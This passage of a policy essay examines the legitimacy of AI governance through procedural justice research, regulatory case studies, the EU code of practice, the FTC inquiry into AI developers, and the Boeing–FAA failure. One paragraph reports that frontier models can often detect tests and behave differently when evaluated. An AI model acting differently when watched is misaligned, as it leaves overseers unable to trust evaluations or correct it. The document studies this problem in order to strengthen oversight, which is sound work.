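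These reasons don't justify secrecy about how a decision was reached. Not For Private Gain lists several things that OpenAI has not made public, including when and why the Safety and Security Committee asked for its two delays. The company also hasn't explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, although that definition sets the limits of the committee's power. A short statement on either would not help a terrorist, and neither would disclosing the criteria for releasing a model, the main reasons for a particular release or the financial interests of those who approved it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for its outside assessors. Directors who run companies that buy from OpenAI seem to need such rules at least as much.

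In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri similarly argues that where nobody can explain every output of an AI system, its operator can publish stable principles, give plain reasons for important decisions and let people ask for a review. De Fine Licht's experiments suggest that the public may also respond better to brief reasons than to full openness when lives are at stake. Reviews are harder to arrange for a model release than for a rejected insurance claim, but a developer could let an outside body examine its reasons before the release.

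Frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them, with an accuracy approaching 80% in research that Rost cites, and may behave differently as a result. So an institute could publish every test and every answer and still give a misleading picture of how a model acts in ordinary use, a problem that police forces and town councils do not face. The institute should therefore report how confident it is that the model did not recognise the test.

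### Scoring AI governance on six dimensions

In a paper published in April 2026, Rost takes six requirements for legitimate authority from political theory and rates six governance arrangements on each as strong, adequate, strained or failing. The voluntary safety commitments of companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI received the lowest ratings.

| Dimension | What Rost asks | Companies' voluntary commitments | UK institute | EU AI Act |
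|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do those affected get public reasons they could reasonably accept? | Failing | Strained | Strained |
| Accountability | Must decision-makers inform and answer to an independent body that can impose consequences? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt the AI system? | Strained | Failing | Adequate |
| Non-domination | Can those affected effectively challenge decisions? | Failing | Strained | Strained |
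| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the lowest level that can use it well? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience | Does the arrangement survive the failure of one part? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |

By comparison, the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI rates adequate or strong on everything except resilience. The FDA can recall a product, whereas the British institute cannot require access to one.

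Rost acknowledges that these are one person's judgments, made with a framework the same person designed, and offers them as hypotheses for other raters to test. Some look debatable. The British institute fails on corrigibility because it can't compel companies to change anything, while the companies' own commitments are rated as merely strained because the companies can correct themselves. But the corrigibility question is worded to be about correction from outside, so the commitments should fail too, and Rost admits that a reviewer could reasonably say so.

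A bigger problem with the failing grade for legitimacy is that its explanation uses a different test from the question. Rost asks whether an arrangement offers public reasons that people could reasonably accept, but the explanation begins with the lack of democratic authorisation. AI companies publish long justifications of their safety policies, which might earn them at least a "strained" on the question as written. No private company has democratic authorisation, so every private company would fail the other test, whatever its business. Stone and Mittelstadt make the same point about employers who hire staff under ordinary law.

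Rost could answer that the paper rates a system of governance, and that these commitments stand in for the regulation that a bakery already has. Food inspectors don't let bakers write the hygiene rules and grade their own kitchens. This is a good answer for decisions that endanger people who never agreed to the risk, such as releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon, but a much weaker one for decisions about how a chatbot writes poems or what a subscription costs. Political criteria suit an AI company to the extent that it exercises something like political power, and a single grade for all its commitments hides how much that power varies between decisions.

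The accountability grade is also out of date. Rost writes that companies report on themselves with no external verification and that no body can impose consequences. That claim was already too sweeping in April, when OpenAI had agreements with two attorneys general and could face penalties under Californian law, and the outside assessors arrived in November. These checks are narrow, and OpenAI helped design several of them, but "strained" might now be a fairer grade than "failing".

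Abiri argues that fair procedures inside a company can make its decisions less arbitrary and teach its staff to give reasons, but can't give the company the public authorisation it lacks. On this view, OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust are worth having, and critics can judge them by how well they restrain the people in charge, but neither could settle whether a private company should be making the decision at all.

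The developers don't claim that their internal arrangements are enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments for common rules on transparency and accountability, and for stronger public institutions to test models before release. It also argues that governments should adopt agreed safeguards now and strengthen them later, rather than wait for a perfect law. If governments took this advice, developers would no longer set all of the standards or do all of the testing themselves. Governments would still have to decide whether the public testers could stop a release, which the British institute can't do today.

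## Whether fair regulators get more compliance from companies

If governments set more of the standards and did more of the testing, AI developers would more often have to accept decisions they disliked. Procedural justice theory suggests that developers would comply more readily with a regulator that listened to them and treated them the same as their rivals. The effect would work through a company's managers, who can feel respected or insulted and who decide how much effort goes into following the rules.

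Lind and colleagues' study of court arbitration included people who acted for companies. But they only had to decide whether to accept an award, whereas obeying a regulator takes years of work by a whole organisation. Researchers first tested the theory on that kind of compliance in Australian nursing homes.

### Inspectors in Australian nursing homes

In 1987 the Australian government began taking over the inspection of nursing homes from the states. It introduced 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. At least two inspectors, one of them a nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. They rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. They then discussed the ratings with the staff, and the home had six weeks to object to the final report.

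In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), the criminologists John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai asked whether companies exploit inspectors who trust them or repay that trust. They studied 410 nursing homes and interviewed their directors of nursing. Compliance improved after encounters in which managers believed inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. However, inspectors were warier of homes that seemed likely to slip into poor care, so the managers who felt trusted may have been running homes that would have done well anyway.

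*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) tested several aspects of fairness separately. Inspectors returned to 341 of the nursing homes in the study, mostly after 18 to 20 months, and the researchers sent a questionnaire to the 238 directors who were still in the same job. The main analysis covers 192 homes and compares the number of standards, out of 31, that each met at the second inspection with the number predicted from its first score.

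Their list of aspects is close to Leventhal's. "Control" covers whether inspectors gave directors a chance to express their point of view, took notice of it and let it influence the ratings, so it combines voice with influence. The researchers measured accuracy by how many ratings the director agreed with.

| Aspect of fairness | Correlation with directors' satisfaction with the inspection programme | Significant link with improved compliance |
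|---|---|---|
| Ethicality (respect for directors' rights) | .46 | No |
| Control | .44 | Yes |
| Correctability | .44 | No |
| Consistency | .38 | No |
| Impartiality | .27 | No |
| Accuracy | .08 | No |
| All except accuracy, combined | .54 | No |

Directors who thought the process fair were much more satisfied with the programme, and their satisfaction was barely related to their homes' ratings (correlations of .01 and .15). But their homes did not clearly improve more than other homes. Research on policing has similarly found that better encounters with police don't reliably change people's behaviour.

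The combined result is imprecise. Each extra point on the fairness scale, which runs from 0 to 10, went with 0.15 more standards met, with a standard error of 0.20. The 95% confidence interval is therefore:

0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.20 = −0.24 to 0.54

The study did not detect an effect of general fairness, but it can't rule out a useful one. Going from the bottom of the fairness scale to the top could mean anything from about two fewer standards met to about five more.

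The result for control is the best evidence here that voice improves compliance, but it has weaknesses. Directors answered the questions after the second inspection, so those who had just received better ratings may have been more likely to remember being listened to. Makkai and Braithwaite also tested six aspects, so there was up to about a one in four chance that at least one would pass the usual threshold by luck (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26, if the tests were independent). A fluke is less likely than that suggests, because they had watched 58 inspections and expected control to matter most.

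A separate check on 50 homes makes it less likely that inspectors simply gave higher marks to directors they let argue. In that check, independent inspectors agreed very closely (reliability of .93 to .96). An AI regulator would need a similar check, because a developer could talk its evaluators into a better report without making its model safer.

Praise had a clearer effect than fairness. Inspectors reported how often they gave praise, such as credit for improvements or encouragement, and homes visited by teams that praised more went on to comply better. An increase of one standard deviation in praise was associated with about 1.5 more standards met (2.43 × 0.62). Because these answers came from inspectors, the result can't be explained by directors answering more favorably when they were pleased with a good rating. Praise isn't one of Tyler's four elements, though it is one way to show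 respect.

How inspectors express disapproval seems to matter too. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) used the same nursing-home research to test the idea that an authority should condemn a failure while still treating those responsible as members of the community. Compliance improved after visits from teams with this attitude and fell by about as much after visits from teams that stigmatised offenders. Results for teams that were merely tolerant were in between. The approach had no effect where the home and the inspectors had no ongoing relationship, so it may suit an institute that works with the same developers for years better than an official who sends one letter.

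These results come from an industry that was unusually content with its regulator. Directors agreed with all 31 ratings in 42% of homes, and with 28.5 on average. Hardly anyone appealed, so many directors had no opinion on whether they could get a mistake corrected. Makkai and Braithwaite warn that other aspects of fairness may matter more where companies are less happy with their regulator.

A good compliance score can also conceal poor care. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes "ritualism", in which people follow the required procedure but forget its purpose. When inspectors told one American nursing home to set goals for its residents, it produced goals such as smoking in their rooms only three days a week. An AI developer could respond to a demand for risk assessments in much the same way, and a regulator that counted documents would record full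 compliance.

### People who doubt the law, and managers who pollute

Most nursing-home directors did not strongly object to the standards. Some AI companies do object to the rules themselves, so it matters whether fair treatment still increases compliance among people who think a law is wrong.

Murphy, Tyler and Curtis (2009), in *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, used three surveys, on taxation, social security and law enforcement, to examine whether fair treatment is linked to compliance. They distinguish the legitimacy of an authority from the legitimacy of the laws it enforces. In all three areas, fair treatment was more strongly associated with compliance among people who questioned the laws than among those who accepted them. This is probably because people who accept a law mostly obey it anyway, so fair treatment can do less to increase their compliance.

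This is more hopeful than the evidence that distrusted police get less credit for behaving well. The two findings are compatible, because someone can dislike a tax and still have an open mind about the tax office. Murphy (2016), in *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, followed tax offenders over time and again found that fair treatment could improve compliance among people who resisted or dismissed the authority. But that study relied on self-reported compliance. All these surveys are also of individuals, who, unlike companies, don't have legal departments to challenge rules they object to.

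A later study surveyed people inside companies, and its results are weak. For *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018) wrote to people with environmental responsibilities at companies across the United States, and 717 of them (about 12%) logged in to the survey. Respondents read vignettes in which a manager ignores an agency's order, mislabels hazardous waste or releases too much of a toxic substance into a waterway. In others, a manager does more than the law requires by cutting pollution further or adding security around stored chemicals. Respondents then rated how likely they would be to do the same.

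The survey also asked respondents what they thought regulators should do, such as let people defend their behaviour or treat similar cases alike. Rorie and colleagues tested 20 links between these opinions and particular kinds of behaviour. Only two were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. Respondents who valued being heard were more willing to add security, and those who thought the government should leave the blameless alone were less willing to ignore an order.

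Rorie and colleagues suggest that fairness matters when a company deals directly with officials, as it would in both of these cases, but not when officials are remote. This fits the nursing-home research and the theory's origins in personal encounters. However, they offered this explanation after seeing which results were significant. Their survey is also only an indirect test of the theory, because it measured what people valued in a regulator and nobody in the vignettes was treated fairly or unfairly.

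Requests from a supervisor had a more consistent effect. When a vignette included one, people were generally more willing both to break the rules and to go beyond them. If AI companies work similarly, a regulator could win over the safety staff it meets every week and still fail to influence a release, because the chief executive wants the model out quickly.

### Persuasion backed by penalties

In 1992 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed responsive regulation, which combines cooperation with punishment. In their pyramid model, a regulator starts at the base by trying to persuade the company and moves up through increasingly severe measures if that fails. Most companies should never reach the top. *Designing safer health care through responsive regulation* (Healy and Braithwaite, 2006) adds that a regulator must also be willing to move back down once the company complies.

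A company keeps some control even while being punished if the regulator will lift the penalty once the problem is fixed. An inspector in New Jersey told Makkai and Braithwaite why nursing homes rarely appealed against a ban on new admissions: "As soon as you fix this, it's lifted." An AI regulator that restricts a model could likewise tell the developer exactly which fault to repair, and end the restriction when independent tests confirm the repair.

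Supporters of responsive regulation argue that cooperation needs a credible threat of punishment. Following rules costs money, so a company that behaves well will lose business to one that cheats unless someone punishes the cheat. Rorie and colleagues cite research suggesting that penalties reassure law-abiding companies as well as deterring others. A regulator that can't discipline the largest firm in its industry also can't be neutral, even if it treats every company politely. If the regulator has no power to act on what companies tell it, they have little reason to take part in hearings except to lobby.

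Penalties still need to seem fair to work properly. The head of an American nursing-home association said that an owner who resented a fine would take the money out of residents' food and blame the government. The association has an interest in making fines sound harmful, but companies can pass on the cost of a penalty in ways that a driver with a speeding ticket can't. An AI developer, for example, might pay a fine out of its safety budget.

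The nursing-home data give only partial support to the argument about penalties. The researchers estimated how much a director had to fear from breaking the rules by asking about five sanctions, from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's licence. For each sanction, they multiplied:

chance of detection × chance of punishment if detected × severity of the punishment

In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai found some evidence that nursing homes complied better when directors thought detection was likely, but no evidence that the likelihood or severity of punishment mattered. In *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) partly confirmed the detection result with data collected over time. The combined measure had no detectable effect in the 1996 analysis.

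This doesn't mean that the government could have abolished the penalties without consequence. Every home faced the same federal sanctions, so the researchers could compare only what directors believed about them. They had no comparison group of homes whose inspectors lacked power. The claim that fair treatment needs a sanction behind it is reasonable, but it rests more on theory and case studies than on these numbers.

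One of those cases involved an American home with rat droppings, missing medication records and a patient who had died after staff failed to attempt resuscitation. The inspectors thought it should probably close. But another home's lawyer had recently given them such a rough time that they couldn't face a second fight, so they took only weak action even though they had strong legal powers.

### How an AI developer differs from a nursing home

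A frontier developer can afford many more lawyers than a nursing home, and a $2,000 fine would hardly affect it. An AI regulator therefore needs much larger penalties and enough money to defend them in court.

Access to information is probably a bigger problem. Two inspectors could learn a lot about a nursing home in a day by walking around it and looking for problems such as bedsores. Braithwaite and colleagues also found that homes' self-assessments closely matched the government's (a correlation of .88). An AI developer knows far more than any outsider about how it trained a model and which tests went badly, and evaluators can't see the results it hides.

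Poor information weakens even a very large penalty. Suppose that obeying a rule would delay a release and cost a developer $50 million, while breaking it risks a $500 million fine. If the regulator has a 5% chance of noticing and punishes half of the violations it notices, the expected fine is:

0.05 × 0.5 × $500 million = $12.5 million

The company would save money by breaking the rule. If the chance of detection rose to 40%, the expected fine would be $100 million and obeying would be cheaper. These invented figures show why access to a developer's records and staff could matter more than a higher maximum fine. A regulator may get better access if staff trust it, but the regulator may also come to depend on the company's own engineers, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing.

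There are also very few frontier developers, so their staff and the regulator's will get to know each other, which makes fair treatment more likely to improve compliance. But each company is harder to punish when it holds much of the expertise the government needs. Good research is also difficult because there are too few developers to follow a sample of 192 from one inspection to the next.

Nursing homes compete mainly with others nearby, which have the same inspectors. AI developers also compete with companies in other countries, which may follow looser rules. A manager could find the regulator courteous, consistent and open to argument but still resist a rule because they believe a foreign rival will ignore it. Only enforcement abroad or an international agreement would address that concern.

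The director who met the inspectors usually ran the nursing home, but the people at an AI company who work with government evaluators may have little say over when it releases a model. Good relations between these staff and the evaluators won't necessarily affect the decisions that matter most.

### Who signed the EU code of practice

The available AI cases don't show what the same companies would have done under a fairer or less fair regulator, so they can suggest motives but not how much fair treatment affects compliance.

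The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts wrote the code after consulting many interested groups. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show that they comply in some other way.

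Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong path on AI. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the code as "overreach", and that the initial list contained no Chinese companies.

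Meta reportedly objected to the rules' content and cost, and did not complain that nobody had listened. xAI's complaint of "overreach" could also be about cost, or it could mean that the code demands more than the law allows, which would be a claim about the Commission's right to decide. xAI's choice of chapters suggests that content mattered more to it than procedure, because a company that thought the whole process unfair would have had reason to reject all three. However, each chapter had its own authors, and some may have listened to xAI more than others did.

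The code's late release gave companies a possible complaint about process. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the Commission had planned to release it on 2 May 2025 but published it on 10 July. That left just over three weeks before the Act's obligations took effect on 2 August. Most of the leading developers still signed the code.

AI companies had good reasons to sign the EU code of practice that had nothing to do with fairness. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. This resembles the base of the responsive regulation pyramid, where companies that cooperate get lighter treatment. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies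 to sign, although Meta's refusal shows that they could say no. Because signing brought these benefits, we can't tell from a company's signature whether it thinks the Commission has a right to regulate it.

Signing the EU's code of practice also gives companies a continuing voice. In January 2026 the AI Office held the first meeting of a task force where signatories discuss guidance and technical developments. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have joined. If voice improves compliance, members should follow the code more closely over time. But members were more willing to cooperate from the start, so comparing them with Meta, which did not sign, would not show that the task force caused the difference.

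Murphy and colleagues' finding suggests that the AI Office may have the most to gain from treating Meta well, because Meta objects to the rules themselves. When the Office checks whether Meta complies by other means, it could give the company the same clear reasons and chances to reply as everyone else. Treating Meta more harshly for refusing a voluntary code might convince the company that the code was never voluntary.

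### Testing agreements with the British and American institutes

The British and American institutes test models under voluntary agreements, so a developer's cooperation seems to be better evidence of willing acceptance than obedience to a regulator would be. The institutes have to give companies a reason to stay involved. Part of that reason may be good treatment, such as careful handling of trade secrets and a chance to correct factual errors before a report comes out. But companies also get free expert testing and can tell customers and politicians that a government has examined their models.

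Companies that object to testing can decline, offer less access or provide a model too late for thorough tests, all without saying why. An outsider therefore can't tell whether they object to the cost or to a lack of voice, neutrality or reasons. In the nursing-home study, by contrast, the researchers knew how every home in the sample had scored, including those whose directors disliked the process.

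The British institute can't move to a higher level of the pyramid. If a developer turns it away, it can appeal to the company's sense of responsibility or ask ministers to get involved. The nursing-home results suggest that voluntary testing is also poor at detecting problems, because a company that expects bad results can avoid the test, however courteously the institute treats it.

A more useful sign of legitimacy would be how a company responds to an unwelcome result. If an institute found a serious fault, and the developer fixed it and offered its next model for testing, the hope of good publicity would not easily explain that response, though fear of new laws still could. To separate the effect of legitimacy from that of fear, institutes could vary part of their procedure, such as whether developers may reply to a draft report, and see whether access and repairs improve. Because there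 are so few developers, institutes would have to vary the procedure from one test to the next instead of comparing groups of companies.

### The FTC's demands

The FTC's inquiry is compulsory. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that it began in the summer of 2026 and concerns possible violations of consumer protection law. In mid-October the agency sent each company more than 50 pages of demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

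*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", and reports no public objection from the company to how the agency was proceeding. A company's lawyers would also advise it to respond this way to an agency that can take it to court.

Anthropic indirectly raised the issue of neutrality. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's filing to sell shares to the public warned investors it could face "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on AI safety. The filing did not name President Trump or the administration, but Axios, quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), called the subtext clear. Anthropic also said the inquiry could be expensive and could force it to change how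 it designs its models.

Filings like this are a poor guide to whether managers feel unfairly treated. Companies list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. Anthropic also filed on the day the FTC demanded testimony, so the warning was not a response to that demand.

Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, suggests that the agency's focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's fears. The evidence she reports is mixed. The FTC confirmed demands for testimony only at Anthropic, but its spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received them too, and OpenAI had received a similar subpoena. Without knowing who else must testify and why, the public can't tell whether the FTC has singled Anthropic out. The agency could publish the criteria it uses to choose companies, which would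 reveal nothing confidential.

Companies can more easily suspect the FTC of bias because its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models immediately and fix it. Ferguson is therefore helping to set the president's AI policy while leading an investigation of AI companies. He may be entirely fair to all of them, but a company that disagrees with the president has an obvious reason to doubt it.

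Whether Anthropic hands over the subpoenaed documents will reveal little about how legitimate it considers the FTC, because the law gives it few alternatives. Its willingness to report problems that officials haven't discovered would be more informative. If the company believes its reports will help a hostile agency build a case, it may be slower to volunteer them, even while meeting every subpoena deadline.

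## Whether legitimacy helps or hinders oversight

One reason for overseers to want legitimacy is that a regulator may learn about problems late if a company considers it hostile, as could happen between Anthropic and the FTC. But people who trust an authority may stop checking what it does. Much also depends on whose legitimacy is growing, because trust may help an overseer control developers but may also help a developer persuade people that it needs no overseer.

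### Information, costly orders and changes of government

In the late nineteenth century, the agents who enforced the US federal liquor tax had legal power but very little help from the public. Neighbours warned moonshiners that the tax collectors were coming, and few people would serve as informants, witnesses or jurors. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* (Thacher, 2019) retells this history from the work of historian Wilbur Miller. An AI overseer could have the same difficulty, because an engineer who knows that a company hid a failed safety test can choose whether to speak, much as the moonshiners' neighbours could.

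The tax agents eventually got the cooperation they needed by concentrating on people who knew they were breaking the law, offering clemency widely and limiting what they seized, not by being more polite. Thacher concludes that their legitimacy depended on what they did rather than how they did it. This is a single historical case, but it suggests that legitimacy can bring in information even when fair procedure is not its source. An AI regulator might get more reports of accidents by promising leniency to companies that come forward than by giving them a better hearing.

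Legitimacy might also make a costly order easier to bear. If a regulator halted the release of a powerful model, the developer could lose a fortune, and its managers and investors would have every reason to fight back. MacCoun describes a survey by Tyler and Huo of Californians who had dealt with the police or the courts. It separated willing acceptance of a decision from compliance with it (the figures are standardised coefficients):

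| What people thought of the authority | Link with acceptance | Link with compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Its motives were trustworthy | .46 | .12 |
| It treated them fairly | .32 | .06 |
| The outcome was fair | .09 | .07 |

Tyler and Huo attribute the weaker links with compliance to fear of force or punishment. So a regulator with the power to stop a release might not need much legitimacy to get a company to withhold a model. It would need legitimacy more in the following months, when the company decides whether to sue, lobby for a weaker law or look for a loophole.

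A study of dismissed workers suggests how much this could matter. In 2000, Lind and three other researchers surveyed 996 people who had been fired or laid off. Whether they filed a wrongful termination claim correlated most strongly with how the employer treated them during the dismissal, ahead of how much they could expect to win. Interviews four months later suggested that the treatment influenced the decision to sue, rather than the reverse. The researchers estimated that honest and respectful treatment would have saved employers $13,200 per dismissal. A company's directors would probably give more weight to money than a dismissed worker does, because they answer to shareholders.

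The third possible benefit is that rules might outlast the government that made them. The better evidence for this concerns legal procedure, not public belief. In *The Procedure Fetish*, a critique of American administrative law, Bagley (2019) acknowledges that procedure can protect existing rules. Early in President Trump's first term, courts repeatedly rebuked agencies for suspending Obama-era rules without following the required steps, whether or not the public thought the rules legitimate.

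But officials can stop enforcing a rule without repealing it, and American courts rarely review a decision not to enforce. The Environmental Protection Agency took far fewer enforcement actions against polluters in the same period. Public support could matter here, because a government that quietly abandons a popular safety rule risks losing votes. That seems plausible for AI, given how many Americans want safety standards, but none of these studies tested it. Legitimacy is also not always necessary for results. In the hot-spot trial, recorded crime fell without any clear rise in police legitimacy.

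### When fair treatment pacifies people

The study of dismissed workers can also support the opposite conclusion. Some of the people who didn't sue because their employer had been kind to them may have had good cases. The money employers saved may be compensation that workers deserved and never got.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley showed in a 1990 experiment how easily this can happen. Students did a simulated job in which an experimenter set their workload. Some had no say. Others were given a tentative, demanding target, gave their opinions and then got a target closer to what they wanted. A third group was told the target was final, gave their opinions, and was then given the same target again in "a calm and reassuring tone". This group thought the process less fair than those who spoke before the decision did, but fairer than the students with no say did. They also felt they had more control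 than the students with no say, although they had no control over the target.

The experimenter had openly told participants that nothing would change. Lind and colleagues warned that an authority could expect an even better response if it hid this. MacCoun calls this danger "false consciousness", the Marxist idea that institutions keep people ignorant of how the system treats them. He gives the example of an insurance executive who asked to meet two justice researchers to learn how to make clients' meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

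In Chicago, the police used the theory on a much larger scale. Garry McCarthy, who became police superintendent in 2011, summed up procedural justice as "It's not what you do, it's how you do it". Thacher reports that recorded street stops roughly tripled in McCarthy's first two years, while the force trained thousands of officers to explain each stop respectfully, which McCarthy called "selling" the stop. A later American Civil Liberties Union analysis suggested that nearly half of the stops lacked a recorded legal justification. Courteous officers may therefore have persuaded many people to put up with searches that should not have happened.

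Thacher objects that a police force can become more courteous without addressing the harder question of when to stop people at all. Milwaukee's police department also made more stops, but it told officers to prefer warnings to tickets and arrests, and to keep searches to a minimum. The ACLU still sued in 2017, alleging that the department did too little to make sure stops were lawful. An AI overseer has the same choice between explaining its decisions better and setting stricter limits on what it will permit.

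The legal scholar Zalnieriute applies the criticism to AI in *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*. "Procedural fetishism" is a strategy companies and states use to draw attention to safeguards such as audits and impact assessments, and away from how much power they hold. Zalnieriute describes Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, as a reform meant to make Facebook look just whether or not its policies change. Zalnieriute argues instead for binding legal duties, along with taxing AI companies, breaking them up and turning some AI technologies into public utilities.

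The Oversight Board partly fits this description, because it can overrule Facebook on an individual post but its advice on general policy does not bind the company. But Zalnieriute does not measure whether the board has made anyone less interested in Facebook's power. An audit distracts from the question of power only if nobody can act on what it finds. Tougher laws also need procedures. If a government banned a dangerous kind of training, someone would have to inspect the companies, hear their explanations and decide whether they had broken the ban.

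The pacification argument also assumes that fair process has a strong effect, which it rarely had in the Swedish experiments on public decisions. The danger is probably greatest where someone deals in person with a considerate official, such as a whistleblower who has a sympathetic interview with an overseer and then doesn't notice that nothing happens. MacCoun suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does. An overseer could make that comparison easier by publishing how often complaints and public comments change its decisions.

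### Boeing, the FAA and the cost of trust

Trust can also weaken the overseer's own checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the work of certifying that new planes are safe. This saves public money and draws on the people who know the aircraft best. This arrangement failed badly with Boeing's 737 MAX. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

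A US House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. FAA staff also told the committee that managers had overruled the agency's own experts to suit Boeing.

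The FAA's mistake about the 737 MAX affected more countries because the agency had a good reputation, and foreign regulators had relied heavily on its approval of the plane. After the second crash, China, Britain and the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did. Tyler and Huo explain this kind of reliance by arguing that if we believe someone means well, "we need not seek to anticipate his or her particular actions". Relying on that belief saves effort, but it leaves nobody checking when the belief is wrong.

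A defender of trust could reply that money and politics explain the Boeing case better than trust does. Congress had encouraged delegation, and the FAA didn't have enough engineers to do everything itself. If so, a more suspicious FAA would still have needed Boeing's staff. Overseers can also trust people and check on them at the same time, as some of the Australian nursing-home inspectors did.

An AI institute that relies on a developer's own tests is in a similar position to the FAA, whether its staff are friendly or suspicious. Assessors who work inside a company for months could end up in the same position, because they depend on its employees for access and explanations. An overseer can reduce this risk by rotating its staff and repeating some of the company's tests itself. It should also be careful about what its approval implies, since a developer can gain legitimacy from the overseer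 by using a government test to reassure customers, just as Boeing could with an FAA certificate.

### Procedure that slows an agency down

Lawyers often argue that the many procedures American agencies must follow make the agencies legitimate and stop industries from capturing them. Bagley replies that procedures serve those goals only indirectly and may undermine both. In an essay version published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he says we should judge agencies' legitimacy "by how well [they work]" instead of by how tightly the law constrains them.

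The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required an agency making an ordinary rule only to announce the proposal, let people comment and briefly explain the result. Courts and Congress later added requirements, so an agency now also has to disclose the evidence it relies on and answer every important comment, and it may have to start again if the final rule differs too much from the proposal. A White House office with about four dozen staff also reviews between 415 and 831 significant actions a year, or roughly nine to 17 per employee. Companies can then challenge the rule in court, where about one in three challenges succeeds on some ground.

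Each step may be reasonable, but together they cause long delays. Opponents get more time to lobby, and agencies avoid ambitious rules that might end up in court. Notice & Comment's *The Procedure Fetish*, a blog post introducing the article, says that Republican policymakers have pushed for more procedural rules knowing that these would hamstring federal agencies. If opponents of regulation want more procedure, procedure probably does more than make regulation more acceptable.

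The delays also help regulated companies more than the people a rule protects. A company can sue because complying would cost it money, but the people protected may have no right to sue. In one case, a consumer group challenged a car-safety standard as too weak, and a federal court dismissed the suit because the extra risk to any driver was too speculative to count as an injury. A developer could easily bring a case against an AI testing rule it thought too strict, but someone who thought the rule too lax might fail for the same reason as the consumer group, since the harm would be a slightly higher chance of a disaster.

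Two political scientists found some evidence against this view when they counted federal rules over several decades. Agencies still issued many rules, and fairly quickly. Bagley answers that the concern is about major rules, not routine ones, and that an agency may produce many weak rules because strong ones are too hard to defend. A count of issued rules can't settle this, because it leaves out the rules that agencies never attempted.

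The steps that procedural justice theory recommends, such as giving reasons, applying the same criteria to every company and listening to objections, take days or weeks. Years of review and litigation mainly serve other purposes, such as controlling costs or protecting property. An AI regulator could order a company to hold back a dangerous model at once and give it a hearing within a week. De Fine Licht's experiments suggest that explaining a decision afterward can win almost as much acceptance as full openness, so the regulator may lose little legitimacy by acting first. The hearing would still need a short deadline, because a mistaken order does more harm the longer it lasts.

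The complaints that procedure pacifies people and that it earns no trust can both be right if they concern different audiences. A person who meets a respectful official may come away too satisfied, while millions of people never hear that an agency answered 10,000 comments. An overseer therefore probably gains very little public legitimacy from the most elaborate parts of its rule-making.

### Whether well-behaved companies weaken the demand for law

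A developer's legitimacy raises a different problem from an overseer's. If companies already seem to be behaving well, the public may see less need for a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this for environmental rules through experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand such rules.

Participants said whether they supported strict government measures, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then read about voluntary action by companies and answered again. The action was either deep (containers with 70% recycled content) or shallow (30%), and involved either the whole industry or half of it. Modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, especially when every company took part.

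Malhotra (2019) describes what this could mean for political contests, using simulations based on the results:

| What companies do voluntarily | Contests in which supporters of regulation prevail |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| Whole industry, shallow action | 16% |
| Whole industry, deep action | 4% |

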